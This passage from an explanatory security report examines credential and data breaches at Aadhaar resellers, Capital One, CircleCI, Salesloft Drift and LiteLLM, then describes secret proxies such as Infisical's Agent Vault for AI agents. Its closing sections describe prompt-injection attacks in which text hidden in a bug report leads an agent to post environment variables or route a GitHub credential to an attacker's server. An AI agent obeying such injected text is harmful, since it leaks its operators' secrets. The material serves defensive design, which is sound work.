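The 2025 circular comes closest to addressing delegation by calling for strict identity and access management, so that only authorized people and systems can reach the vault. But it does not specify who may grant that authorization, and Kumar's customers were authorized under the portal's own rules. A useful version would separate the right to read records from the right to create accounts, and require UIDAI to verify each new user. The biometric check that UIDAI reportedly introduced in January 2018 goes further than anything in either circular, because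 it protects residents even when an unauthorized person has a working login.

Sellers have since found other valid credentials. *6 Cents USD per Lookup*, by the security firm Cyderes, describes a service that sold identity records using credentials tied to three licensed organizations. One credential, issued in February 2024 and set to expire in February 2044, had been used to verify real Aadhaar numbers for more than seven months. The companies receiving the requests could not tell them from a paying customer's. The vault rules would not have prevented this, because they govern how an organization stores Aadhaar numbers, not how long its identity-check credentials remain valid.

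## Capital One: stolen decryption rights and tokenized fields

The logins in the hotel and Aadhaar cases gave access to screens meant for people. In March 2019, an outsider used a program's access rights to copy files from Capital One, a large US bank that stored its data with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The files held personal details of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank had encrypted the files, but the stolen rights also let her decrypt them. The bank also made a practice of replacing Social Security numbers, which identify Americans for tax and credit, with tokens, and most of those numbers appear to have stayed protected.

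When Capital One (2019) announced the theft on 29 July, it said most of the information came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019, which contained names, addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and incomes. The thief also obtained about 140,000 Social Security numbers, about 80,000 bank account numbers that customers had linked to their cards, and about 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. She did not get credit card account numbers or customer logins.

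The FBI arrested Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, and a jury convicted her in 2022. Capital One says the government believes it has recovered the data and has no evidence that anyone used it for fraud.

### How an outsider acted as the firewall

On AWS, a program often gets its access through a role, a set of permissions attached to the server it runs on. The program requests temporary credentials for that role from an internal address called the metadata service, so it does not need a stored password. Outsiders cannot normally reach that address.

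One of Capital One's roles belonged to a web application firewall, a program that filters hostile requests to a website. According to press and security-industry accounts collected by Novaes Neto, Madnick and colleagues in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, the intruder used server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider tricks a server into making a request on the outsider's behalf. The bank had misconfigured the firewall, so the firewall passed her request to the metadata service and sent back the role's credentials. She could then send requests to the bank's storage from her own computer with the firewall's permissions.

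In *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, FBI agent Martini (2019) describes three commands in a file that the bank examined. The first obtained the role's credentials, the second listed more than 700 storage folders, and the third copied data from the folders that the role had permission to read. The role's permissions therefore limited what the attacker could take, although the complaint does not give the number of folders they covered.

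A firewall has no obvious need to read card applications. Amazon's view, according to a 2020 court order in a customers' lawsuit cited in BTW Media's *Capital One's metadata breach*, was that the permissions of the firewall's role were probably broader than the bank intended. The court had not tested that claim, and the parties later settled for $190 million. The role also gave access to very old data. If applications had arrived evenly over about 14 years and the bank had deleted each one after two years, the thief would have found roughly 14 million people's applications instead of 100 million.

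Opinions differ on how well the bank could have defended itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach* calls the technique cutting-edge and the bank's chances slim. But in a letter to the bank's chief executive, Warren (2019), a US senator, quoted a press report that some researchers considered the technique commonly known. Capital One's mistake was probably not unusual, since Thompson had written a tool to scan for misconfigured firewalls and prosecutors accused her of taking data from more than 30 other organizations.

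In a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2019), Amazon blamed the misconfigured firewall, "not the underlying infrastructure". That November it released a version of the metadata service that makes a program obtain a session token before it can request credentials. BTW Media explains that this makes forged requests harder. It does not narrow a role's permissions once someone has the credentials.

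### Evidence in the logs

The thief copied the data on 22 and 23 March, but the bank didn't learn of it until 17 July, when a stranger emailed to say that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub.

The bank's logs contained clear signs of the intrusion. According to Martini, the firewall's role did not normally list storage folders, yet it did so several times on 22 March. An alert for any such listing would have produced few false alarms. The copying began the same day, however, so the bank would have had to suspend the role almost immediately to save much of the data. The logs also record an attempt to access the bank's data on 12 March, which could have given the bank ten days' warning.

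The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) finds that the bank failed to assess the risks effectively before it moved to the cloud in about 2015. It also finds weaknesses in network security, data loss controls and alert handling. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. The order does not mention encryption keys or tokens, so it cannot be used to check the bank's account of either.

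### Decrypted files with tokens inside

Capital One said it encrypts data as standard, but that in this incident "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data". Novaes Neto and colleagues point out that the bank did not explain how. Probably either AWS held the key and decrypted each file for any caller with permission to read it, as it does for ordinary encrypted files in its S3 storage, or the bank controlled the key separately and had given the firewall's role permission to use it.

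In either case, the thief could send a read request as the role and receive the decrypted file without stealing the key.

The tokens were a second layer of protection inside the files. In a typical card application, the name, date of birth and income would be readable after decryption, but the Social Security field would contain a token. Capital One said it used a different method and keys for the tokenized fields, and that this data "remained protected."

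Martini also writes that some of the information in the stolen applications, such as Social Security numbers, had been "tokenized or encrypted". But he attributes his description of the data to Capital One, so the complaint does not independently confirm it.

### Why some numbers were still readable

In one of at least two versions of its *Notice of Data Breach* (2019), Capital One tells the recipient that the thief obtained a "Business Tax Identification Number (TIN), which was your Social Security number". Some small-business owners use their own Social Security number for tax. If the bank tokenized the Social Security field but not the business tax field, those owners' Social Security numbers could still be readable in the business tax field.

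The other version confirms that the thief obtained the recipient's Social Security number but does not explain why it was readable. The bank has not said how many people received each version. Warren's letter also mentions small businesses, citing a press report. The blogger Schoening blames an untokenized "employee ID" field but gives no source, and may have confused it with the employer identification number that businesses use.

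In January 2021, 18 months after discovering the breach, Capital One identified another 4,678 customers whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen files. Some of the numbers may have been in places, such as free-text notes, that a search of the obvious fields would miss.

The bank's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* says this brought the number of affected customers to 198,419. That is almost 54,000 more than the original 140,000 and the new cases combined. The filing does not explain the difference, but the total may include people who lost only a bank account number.

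The business tax explanation does not account for the 80,000 bank account numbers, which belonged to customers with secured credit cards. These cards require a deposit. Capital One said it tokenized "account numbers" but did not specify whether that included customers' linked bank accounts. It may have meant only the card account numbers it issued.

The Canadian figures suggest a larger gap. The thief obtained Social Insurance Numbers for about one in six of the Canadians affected, but Social Security numbers for only about one in 700 of the Americans. According to iNFOnews, Canadian applicants could choose whether to give their number, so the million people whose numbers were exposed may include most of those who gave one. Schoening says the bank had not tokenized the Canadian numbers. He again gives no source, but the figures are consistent with his claim, and Capital One's statement names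 only Social Security and account numbers as examples of tokenized fields. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation two days after the announcement, according to its *OPC launches investigation into Capital One breach* (2019).

It is also unclear how many Social Security numbers the tokens protected. Capital One said that more than 99% of Social Security numbers were not compromised, which implies a total of more than 14 million. But it did not say whether it was counting only the numbers in the stolen files or all the numbers the bank held. Numbers in files that the thief never copied would have been safe even without tokens.

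### What kept the tokens safe

Capital One's description of its tokens casts doubt on Schoening's conclusion that tokenization succeeded where encryption failed. The bank calls each token a "cryptographically generated replacement" and refers to keys that unlock the tokenized fields. Schoening thinks the bank used format-preserving encryption, which uses a secret key to turn one nine-digit number into another. If so, the tokens were encrypted Social Security numbers. The PCI Security Standards Council would class them as reversible cryptographic tokens, but Lane of Securosis would not call them tokens.

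Encryption would then have protected the Social Security numbers but not the names and addresses, because the stolen role could not have used the key to the numbers. The table shows what a thief would see in the Social Security field under various arrangements, assuming the stolen role can read and decrypt whole files, as at Capital One.

| Extra protection for the field | Further right held by the stolen role | What the thief can read |
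|---|---|---|
| None | None needed | Social Security number |
| Token | None | Token only |
| Encryption under a separate key | None | Encrypted value only |
| Token | Detokenization | Social Security number |
| Encryption under a separate key | Use of that key | Social Security number |

A token and a separately encrypted field give the same result if the role holds the same rights. The form of the substitute matters only because the thief must not be able to guess the original from it. A fast, unkeyed hash of a nine-digit number would fail that test because there are at most a billion numbers to try. Such a hash fails for Aadhaar numbers too.

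Even when a thief holds both rights, a token vault can slow the theft because it can count and limit the tokens it exchanges, whereas file storage can return thousands of people's records in response to one request. At 50 tokens a second, detokenizing 100 million Social Security numbers would take about 23 days, and a thief would get 8.6 million in the first two days. That delay would not have prevented the Capital One theft, which the company took nearly four months to discover. An encryption service could impose a similar limit if it decrypted each field separately, but not if it gave the caller a key that decrypted them all.

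All this assumes that the firewall's role had no right to detokenize, which the public record does not establish. Capital One said that the keys were different, but did not say which roles could use them. The role's purpose is poor evidence that it lacked this right, because a firewall had no obvious need to read card applications either, and this role could read them.

There is no public evidence that the thief tried to detokenize anything. Decryption seems to have happened as part of reading the files, but detokenization would probably have required a separate request to another system. If she only copied files, she would have left with tokens even if the role had permission to exchange them. If the tokens looked like real Social Security numbers, as Schoening suggests, the thief may not have realized they were tokens.

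A missing right is still the more likely explanation, since a main reason to keep separate keys is to control who can use each one. The role's list of permissions would show whether it had the right, but neither the bank's statement nor the complaint includes that list. A company can check its own systems more directly by acting as each role and asking the vault to exchange a test token. The vault should refuse every role that does not need the original value.

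## Breaches of services that stored customers' credentials

The Capital One thief used one program's credentials to copy one company's files, but a thief who breaches a service that stores credentials for many companies can get into all of their systems. Attackers obtained such credentials from the software-building service CircleCI in 2022, from the chat product Drift in 2025, and from users of the AI gateway LiteLLM in 2026. Software companies often call these credentials "tokens", but they are real secrets rather than harmless substitutes for sensitive data.

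### CircleCI: a stolen session and keys in a running program

CircleCI runs automated jobs that build, test and release its customers' software. A job that fetches source code from GitHub and installs the finished program in an AWS account needs credentials for both. Customers store these credentials with CircleCI, often as environment variables, which are named values that a program can read while it runs.

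On 16 December 2022, malware infected a CircleCI engineer's laptop, and the antivirus software did not detect it. According to CircleCI's incident report (2023), the malware stole a session cookie, the data a browser presents to show that its user has already logged in. The engineer had used two-factor authentication, but the cookie let the intruder impersonate the engineer from another computer without logging in.

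The engineer's job included generating credentials for production systems, the live systems that serve customers. The intruder used that privilege to reach some of CircleCI's databases, explored them on 19 December, and copied customers' environment variables, keys and OAuth tokens on 22 December. An OAuth token lets one service act in a user's account at another without the user's password.

CircleCI had encrypted all of this data at rest, but its software needs the keys to decrypt each secret before a job can use it. The intruder extracted encryption keys from a running process.

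CircleCI's intruder took both the encrypted data and the keys, whereas the Capital One thief probably never held a key. The CircleCI intruder could then decrypt the secrets on any computer without contacting CircleCI again, so no rate limit, distinct-record budget or log would have covered the decryption. If a hardware security module had kept the keys and decrypted one secret at a time, CircleCI could have counted the requests.

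CircleCI did not establish that the intruder decrypted everything, but it told customers to assume so.

### Sixteen days to replace the GitHub credentials

On 29 December, a week after the theft, a customer told CircleCI about suspicious activity involving a GitHub OAuth token. CircleCI confirmed the next day that someone had stolen the token. On 31 December, it began replacing every customer's GitHub OAuth token, although it did not yet know whether the intruder had taken others. By 4 January, it had worked out how the intruder got in. It shut off the engineer's account that afternoon and emailed its customers that night.

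How quickly CircleCI could cancel a credential depended on who had issued it:

| Credential | Who had to act | When |
|---|---|---|
| CircleCI's own project credentials | CircleCI | Revoked together on 5 January |
| CircleCI's own personal credentials | CircleCI | Revoked on 6 January |
| Credentials for Bitbucket, another code-hosting service | CircleCI and Bitbucket's owner, Atlassian | Replaced in 3 hours 35 minutes on 6 January |
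| GitHub OAuth tokens | CircleCI and GitHub | Replaced between 31 December and 7 January |
| AWS keys | Each customer | Warnings sent between 7 and 12 January |
| Other passwords and keys in environment variables | Each customer | No common date |

Replacing the GitHub OAuth tokens took just over a week, even though CircleCI worked with GitHub to raise the limit on requests. A request limit that slows a thief can also slow the replacement of stolen tokens. The last of these tokens remained valid for about 16 days after the theft. Discovering the theft took seven of those days, deciding to replace every token took two, and replacing them took seven.

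Customers who had saved database passwords as environment variables in CircleCI had to change them at the database themselves, because CircleCI could not. To do that, they first had to know which passwords CircleCI held. CircleCI wrote a script that listed a customer's stored secrets, and it added a date field so that customers could check that they had replaced each one. It also opened its audit logs to all customers, including those on the free plan.

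CircleCI has not published the number of customers whose secrets the intruder took. When it released its report, fewer than five customers had told it of intrusions into their other systems. The number who had such intrusions could be higher, because CircleCI could not see where the stolen credentials were used, and some customers may not have noticed.

CircleCI recommended OIDC for future use. With OIDC, a job obtains a temporary credential each time it runs, so a thief who copied the database would find fewer long-lasting secrets in it.

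### Salesloft Drift: authorized access to other companies' records

Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many companies connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. A company authorizes the connection once, and Drift then holds OAuth tokens for that company's Salesforce account.

According to notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. The intruder searched for secrets with GitHub credentials and took environment variables, according to Salesloft's summary of the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. Those secrets may have given the intruder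 access to the AWS environment, but Salesloft does not make that connection in the summary or explain how the intruder first got into GitHub.

From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the stolen OAuth tokens to export data from Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of the intruder's queries, which counted a company's accounts, users and support cases and then retrieved records, with up to 10,000 cases in a single query. Larsen and his colleagues, who work for Google, found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. The queries worked because each company had given Drift permission to make them.

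The intruder's main aim was apparently to find more credentials. After exporting the records, the intruder searched them for passwords, AWS keys and credentials for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases can contain such secrets because customers sometimes paste a key or a log file into a message when they ask for help. Drift's OAuth tokens therefore gave the intruder access to a second, unintended collection of secrets.

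Estimates of the number of victims are around 700. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google described more than 700 organizations as "potentially impacted". The Record's *Salesloft* reports Larsen's stronger claim that Google knew of at least 700 victims. A potentially affected organization may have lost nothing, so 700 is a more reliable count of the companies at risk than of those that lost data. Companies including Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks published accounts of their own losses.

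### Three minutes at Cloudflare

The most detailed account comes from Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and other services for websites. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August. Over the next two days, they listed the types of records, counted them, studied how the support team handled cases, and looked up the limits on Salesforce's API. On 17 August, the intruder started a bulk export that copied the text of the support cases in 3 minutes 22 seconds. They deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

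A rate limit would have done little, since the intruder had checked the limits in advance. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, which does not obviously require the right to export every support case. Restricting Drift's account to the records it needed, or capping the number of distinct records it could read, would have prevented most of the loss.

Salesforce might have prevented all the thefts by accepting Drift's OAuth tokens only from Drift's known internet addresses, since stolen copies would not have worked elsewhere. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of addresses, whereas the intruder reached Cloudflare's account from servers at AWS and the hosting company DigitalOcean. The restriction would have failed if the intruder could send requests through Drift's own servers, which is possible given the intruder's access to Drift's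 AWS environment.

Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, 11 days after the first login. It searched the stolen text, found 104 credentials for its own API and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare told affected customers on 2 September and urged them to replace any other credentials they had shared in a support case, since it could not cancel passwords for other companies' services.

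### Revoking Drift's access

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's OAuth tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, 12 days after the intruder's first known use of them. The revocation ended the intruder's access to hundreds of companies' records without any action by those companies, but it came 151 days after 22 March, when Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion begins.

Salesloft initially indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen OAuth tokens for Drift's email product and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens as well. The advice then changed to treating every credential stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

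Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys instead of OAuth. Salesloft could not revoke these keys, so it told the customers to revoke them at each service. It also took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September to secure it, which left customers' websites without their chat agent.

### LiteLLM: a gateway to AI models

LiteLLM is open-source software, developed by the company BerriAI, that lets programs use AI models from many providers through a single interface. A program sends LiteLLM a request in a standard format, and LiteLLM passes it to the chosen provider with the right API key and returns the answer. A company that uses five providers can switch between them without rewriting its programs, but its LiteLLM installation needs access to all five providers' keys.

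Because LiteLLM sits between programs and providers, it also tends to have access to environment variables and other sensitive settings, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. Most LiteLLM installations run on the user's own machines. Many users download the software from PyPI, the public package index for Python.

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions on PyPI under LiteLLM's name. The group got there through a chain of stolen credentials:

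1. The attackers exploited a misconfigured automated workflow at Trivy, a security scanner, and stole a GitHub credential.
2. Three weeks later, on 19 March, they used it to insert malicious code into 76 of the 77 tagged versions of Trivy's tool for GitHub's automation service, as Akamai describes.
3. A compromised copy of Trivy ran in LiteLLM's release process and read the credentials for publishing new versions.
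4. On 24 March, the attackers used LiteLLM's PyPI credential to upload version 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that all stages of the release process shared one environment, so the Trivy scanner could read long-lived publishing credentials that it did not need. LiteLLM also had not pinned the version of Trivy it used. The process ran on CircleCI, but the attackers did not have to break into CircleCI itself this time, because LiteLLM's setup gave the scanner access to the secrets.

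### What the malicious versions collected

The malware searched the whole machine, not only LiteLLM's own settings. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), it looked for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to servers) and credentials for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. Datadog Security Labs reports that it also looked for command history, cryptocurrency wallets and the secrets of automated build jobs. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

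In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. In version 1.82.8, it also ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. An article by the news site BleepingComputer, reproduced in Fixed Intel's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI package compromised in TeamPCP supply chain attack*, reports that the malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a backdoor that could download further programs.

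Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was the first to report the malware, after it disrupted his computer. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report came after 1 hour 19 minutes and PyPI blocked the downloads after 2 hours 32 minutes.

PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is more plausible than 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 downloads of all versions in 40 minutes, compared with about 258,000 in 2 hours 32 minutes. The malicious versions would account for 46% of the larger total, which is believable because many automated systems fetch the newest version every time they run.

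One company's systems may install the same package hundreds of times a day, so the number of downloads may far exceed the number of victims. Users who had fixed their installation to an older version were not affected, nor were those who used LiteLLM's hosted service or its official ready-made image.

### Tracing the figure of 500,000

Accounts of the attack often give its size as 500,000 but differ on what was counted. Hartman, an instructor at the security training organization SANS, writes in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that the theft affected "an estimated 500,000 corporate identities", but gives no source for the estimate.

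On the day of the attack, unnamed sources told BleepingComputer that there had been about 500,000 "data exfils", apparently meaning separate transfers of stolen data, and that many were duplicates. vx-underground, a group that collects malware samples, reported a similar number. BleepingComputer could not confirm either number.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites vx-underground for the different claim that the attackers had taken data from 500,000 infected machines. It applies this figure to the wider campaign, which included Trivy and other software as well as LiteLLM. Sources have therefore used the same number for transfers, machines and identities. The original reports support only its use for transfers, and the malware could easily have produced duplicates if it sent a machine's secrets again each time Python started.

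Better evidence appeared in August 2026. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock obtained an archive of stolen data containing 433,909 files and linked 118,829 records of automated build jobs to 2,488 company domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, found potential exposure at more than 2,500 organizations in a dataset of roughly 434,000 files. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) cautions that CloudSEK's totals are not a count of victims, and CloudSEK says that a match does not prove a compromise.

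The two datasets are so similar in size that they may be copies of the same archive, in which case the firms' agreement confirms little. "Several hundred thousand stolen files" is still a reasonable description. The number of organizations is less certain, and could be too low as well as too high, because many files contain working secrets but no company name. Names can also be misleading, as when an email address in the stolen data pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the data came from its subsidiary AdsWizz. No published evidence supports a count of 500,000 people or identities.

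### One central store or many installations

Hartman attributes the attack's success to LiteLLM's concentration of long-lived credentials in one place. A gateway does concentrate credentials within a single company, but the malware ran separately on each user's machines, and the attackers did not break into a central store of LiteLLM customers' keys. Many of the stolen files came from automated build jobs, some of which may have installed LiteLLM only because another package required it. Companies that ran the gateway from its official image were safe. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about the danger of installing new software automatically than about gateways as targets.

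| | CircleCI | Salesloft Drift | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Engineer's stolen session | Salesloft's GitHub account | Publishing credential stolen through Trivy |
| Where the credentials were | CircleCI's databases | Drift's AWS environment | Each user's own machines |
| What the attackers did | Copied secrets and encryption keys | Copied OAuth tokens and used them to export records | Copied secrets |
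| Organizations affected | Total not published | At least 700, by Google's count | About 2,500 potentially exposed |
| Time to detection | 7 days from theft to first warning | 12 days from first known use to revocation | 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to first report |
| Who could revoke the credentials | CircleCI and its partners for some, customers for the rest | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google for OAuth tokens, customers for API keys | Each user, at every service concerned |

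The credentials were kept in separate installations, but the losses were not independent because all of the installations relied on the same package. The separation still limited the damage, since a company lost its secrets only if one of its machines installed one of the malicious versions in the few hours before PyPI blocked them. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that stops a machine from installing package versions less than, say, three days old. This would have kept out both malicious versions, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception.

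Of the three attacks, the LiteLLM attack was detected fastest and had the least organized recovery. Anyone could download the package and examine it, which is probably why an outsider recognized the malware so quickly. But BerriAI did not have the stolen credentials on its own systems and could not revoke them for its users. It could only replace its own publishing credentials, publish scripts for finding the malicious versions, and advise anyone who had installed one to replace every secret on the machine. Nearly five months later, Hudson Rock believed that many organizations still had active secrets in the archive without knowing it.

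### Revoking credentials and replacing cards

A credential is in some ways easier to replace than a payment card. A bank can block a stolen PAN quickly, but the customer may have to wait for a new card and then update every subscription that used the old one. A service can cancel an API key it issued and create another within minutes. But the programs that used the old key stop working until someone gives them the new one, so a company that does not know where it uses a key may hesitate to cancel it.

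It is harder to find out whom to warn about a stolen credential than about a stolen card number. The opening digits of a card number identify the bank to contact, but a database password may not show which company or even which database it belongs to. Fast revocation is therefore of little use unless the company keeps a list of the credentials it has stored with each service. CircleCI's customers needed a script to produce such a list.

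A thief can also do more with a stolen credential, before its owner revokes it, than with a PAN. With a PAN, the thief can try to make payments, which the bank may decline or refund. The credentials in these incidents allowed attackers to export customer records, alter a security scanner and publish malware under a trusted name. Each stolen credential could also lead to others, as the chain from Trivy to LiteLLM's users shows, while stolen card numbers do not normally give access to more card numbers.

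Revoking a stolen credential does not undo what an intruder has already done with it. Cancelling the GitHub credential would not remove a guest user the intruder had added, and cancelling an OAuth token does not recover exported records. Credentials copied from a machine also keep working after the owner deletes the malicious package, as IoT Insider points out.

Credentials that expire quickly give some protection even when nobody has noticed the theft. The attackers used Trivy's GitHub credential three weeks after they stole it, which they could not have done if it had expired after an hour. LiteLLM has since moved to PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which issues a short-lived credential for publishing a release. Hartman proposes a credential broker that would give AI agents credentials lasting seconds or minutes.

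Short token lifetimes help less if the thief can obtain replacements. The Drift intruder also stole refresh tokens, which are longer-lasting credentials that a program exchanges for new OAuth tokens. The intruder could have used the refresh tokens to replace each OAuth token as it expired, unless Salesforce also required proof that the request came from Drift.

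## How secret proxies for AI agents use credentials without revealing them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as running a command or calling an online service. Many of these steps need a credential. For example, an agent that fixes bugs may need an API key for the model and a GitHub credential for submitting its changes. Using an agent secret proxy goes further than issuing credentials that expire quickly, because the proxy never gives the agent a copy of the credential.

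### Why an agent should not hold credentials

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that the model treats as instructions. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* gives the example of an agent that resolves issues reported against a software project. Anyone who can report an issue can write text that the agent will read. An attacker might describe a believable bug and add a request to post the program's environment variables in a reply.

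If those variables included the GitHub credential, the attacker could copy it and use it from another computer long after the agent had finished. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that such credentials work for whoever has them.

A sandbox restricts what a program can do on its machine, but it does little to prevent credential misuse. In *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, Bhinder (2026) argues that an agent with a key inside its sandbox can misuse that key in requests that look like legitimate traffic.

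Credentials can also leak with no attacker involved. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) write that when a user pastes an API key into a chat, copies may end up in the conversation history, logs, generated code and error messages. If an outside company runs the model, that company receives the key too.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 API keys in one agent's startup file. On two of the agents' machines, any program could read the file where the agent stored its credentials.

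### One request through Agent Vault

Infisical, which makes software for storing secrets, released an open-source proxy called Agent Vault in April 2026. In *Agent Proxy*, the company later announced a commercial successor that fetches secrets from Infisical's main store instead of keeping its own. Infisical now also calls the commercial version Agent Vault.

Suppose an agent needs to read a bug report in a private GitHub project. With the commercial version, the request takes this path:

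1. A person or program opens a session for the agent. The session gives access to one "access bundle", which lists services and the credential for each. It can last 30 minutes, eight hours or seven days, or never expire.
2. The agent prepares a request to api.github.com. It either leaves out the GitHub credential or puts a placeholder in its place, such as `__github_token__`.
3. A standard setting on the agent's machine directs the request to the proxy, along with a credential for the session.
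4. The proxy checks the session credential. If it is missing, invalid, expired or revoked, the proxy refuses the request.
5. The proxy looks for api.github.com in the access bundle. The bundle can also restrict the agent to certain paths on that site and certain methods, for example allowing it to read but not delete.
6. If the request matches, the proxy inserts the real GitHub credential.
7. The proxy forwards the request to GitHub, which treats it like any other authenticated request.
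8. GitHub's response goes back through the proxy to the agent.

The placeholder is a token for the credential, and the proxy uses the credential without revealing it. The session credential is more valuable to a thief than the placeholder, because anyone who steals the session credential and can reach the proxy can use every service in the bundle. Infisical therefore advises customers to keep the proxy on a private network.

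HTTPS would normally prevent the proxy from reading or changing the request. Infisical's *Security & Architecture*, written when the commercial version was called Agent Proxy, describes a launch command that makes the agent's programs trust certificates the proxy creates for each site. The proxy can then decrypt the request, insert the credential and re-encrypt it all for GitHub. It can also read the other data in that traffic, so the operator has to protect that data as well as the credentials on the proxy's machine.

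The proxy should run on a separate machine from the agent. Infisical warns that containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that exploited a kernel flaw could reach the proxy's secrets.

The proxy keeps secrets in memory to avoid contacting the main store for every request, and it checks for changes every 60 seconds by default. A revoked session can therefore keep working for up to a minute. At 50 requests a second, an agent under an attacker's influence could make another 3,000 requests in that time.

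By default, the version documented as Agent Proxy forwards requests to sites outside the bundle without adding a credential, because agents often need to read public documentation or install packages. A customer can instead restrict the agent to the sites in its bundle. But Agent Vault does not confine the agent, so a program that ignored the proxy setting could still connect to the internet directly. It would have only a useless placeholder to send to GitHub, but the proxy could neither block nor log the connection. Preventing direct connections requires a firewall or a sandbox.

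### What the proxy logs

Infisical logs the method, host, path, status and matched service of each request the proxy handles. It also logs whether the proxy inserted a credential, forwarded the request without one, blocked it or encountered an error. The proxy encrypts these logs and stores them in the customer's AWS storage. Separate audit records show when someone created or revoked a session.

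Each session belongs to the person or program that opened it, so an investigator can trace a request back to that person or program. But if several agents share an identity, the investigator can't tell from the log which one made a request, and each agent has all the access that any of them needs.

The listed fields do not include the request body, so the log could show that an agent posted a comment on GitHub but not that the comment contained a customer's address. Recording the body would help an investigation, but it would also put sensitive data in the log. Paths also need care because some services expect a secret in the web address, and that secret, like a PAN, should stay out of the log.

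### Using, routing and reading a credential

Three rights matter in such a system: using a credential, deciding where the proxy may send it, and reading or exporting it. The version of Infisical's product documented as Agent Proxy has separate permissions for them:

| Right | What the holder can do | Infisical permission |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Send requests to which the proxy adds the credential | "Proxy" on the service |
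| Choose the destination | Set which hosts receive the credential | "Create" or "Edit" on the service |
| Read | See the credential itself | "Read Value" on the secret |

Agents should normally have permission to use services through the proxy but not to read the secrets. Infisical's built-in "Agent" role lets an agent use every service in a project without reading any secret, and a custom role can limit it to particular services. The proxy's built-in role lets it read every secret in the project.

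As with Basis Theory's proxy for card data, someone who can choose where the proxy sends a credential may be able to read it. Suppose a contractor may use and edit the GitHub service but may not read its credential. The contractor changes the service's host from api.github.com to a server they control and sends a request through the proxy. The proxy inserts the GitHub credential, and the contractor reads it in the server's records. If the contractor then changed the host back, little trace would remain except a log entry for a request to an unfamiliar site.

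A system can close this gap by requiring anyone who changes a destination to also have the right to read the credential. Without this check, an operator should treat permission to edit a service as a detokenization right that includes revealing the credential.

Microsoft's *Guidance for applications using the Key Vault libraries* warns of a related danger in ordinary software. A program that lets users supply the address of a secret in Key Vault, the secret store in Microsoft's Azure cloud, may leak its own authentication information. Microsoft therefore tells developers to validate the address first.

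The open-source Agent Vault lets agents propose new destinations, which a person reviews on a web page and can approve with one click. A proposal may refer to a credential already in the vault, so after a prompt injection, an agent could propose an attacker's server under a name like "github-uploads" and ask for the existing GitHub credential to go there. Review prevents this only if the reviewer checks the host and not just the name.

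Other products restrict who can add destinations. AgentSecrets lets only administrators change the list of permitted domains and asks them for a password. PolicyLayer uses three roles (viewer, policy manager and administrator) to control who may read logs, change policy and reveal a credential. Reserving the reveal right for administrators would offer little protection if a policy manager could send credentials to a new destination.

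An approved destination can also be too broad. In the open-source Agent Vault, the pattern `*.github.com` covers every site whose name adds one part before github.com. That is reasonable if GitHub controls all those names. A similar pattern would be dangerous for a hosting company that lets customers choose subdomains, because an attacker could register one and receive the credential.

### Filtering responses

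Even an approved service can return a credential to the agent. Some services repeat parts of a request to help developers find mistakes, and an error message may include the credential that caused the error. If the proxy forwarded such a response unchanged, the agent would receive the credential and could disclose it.

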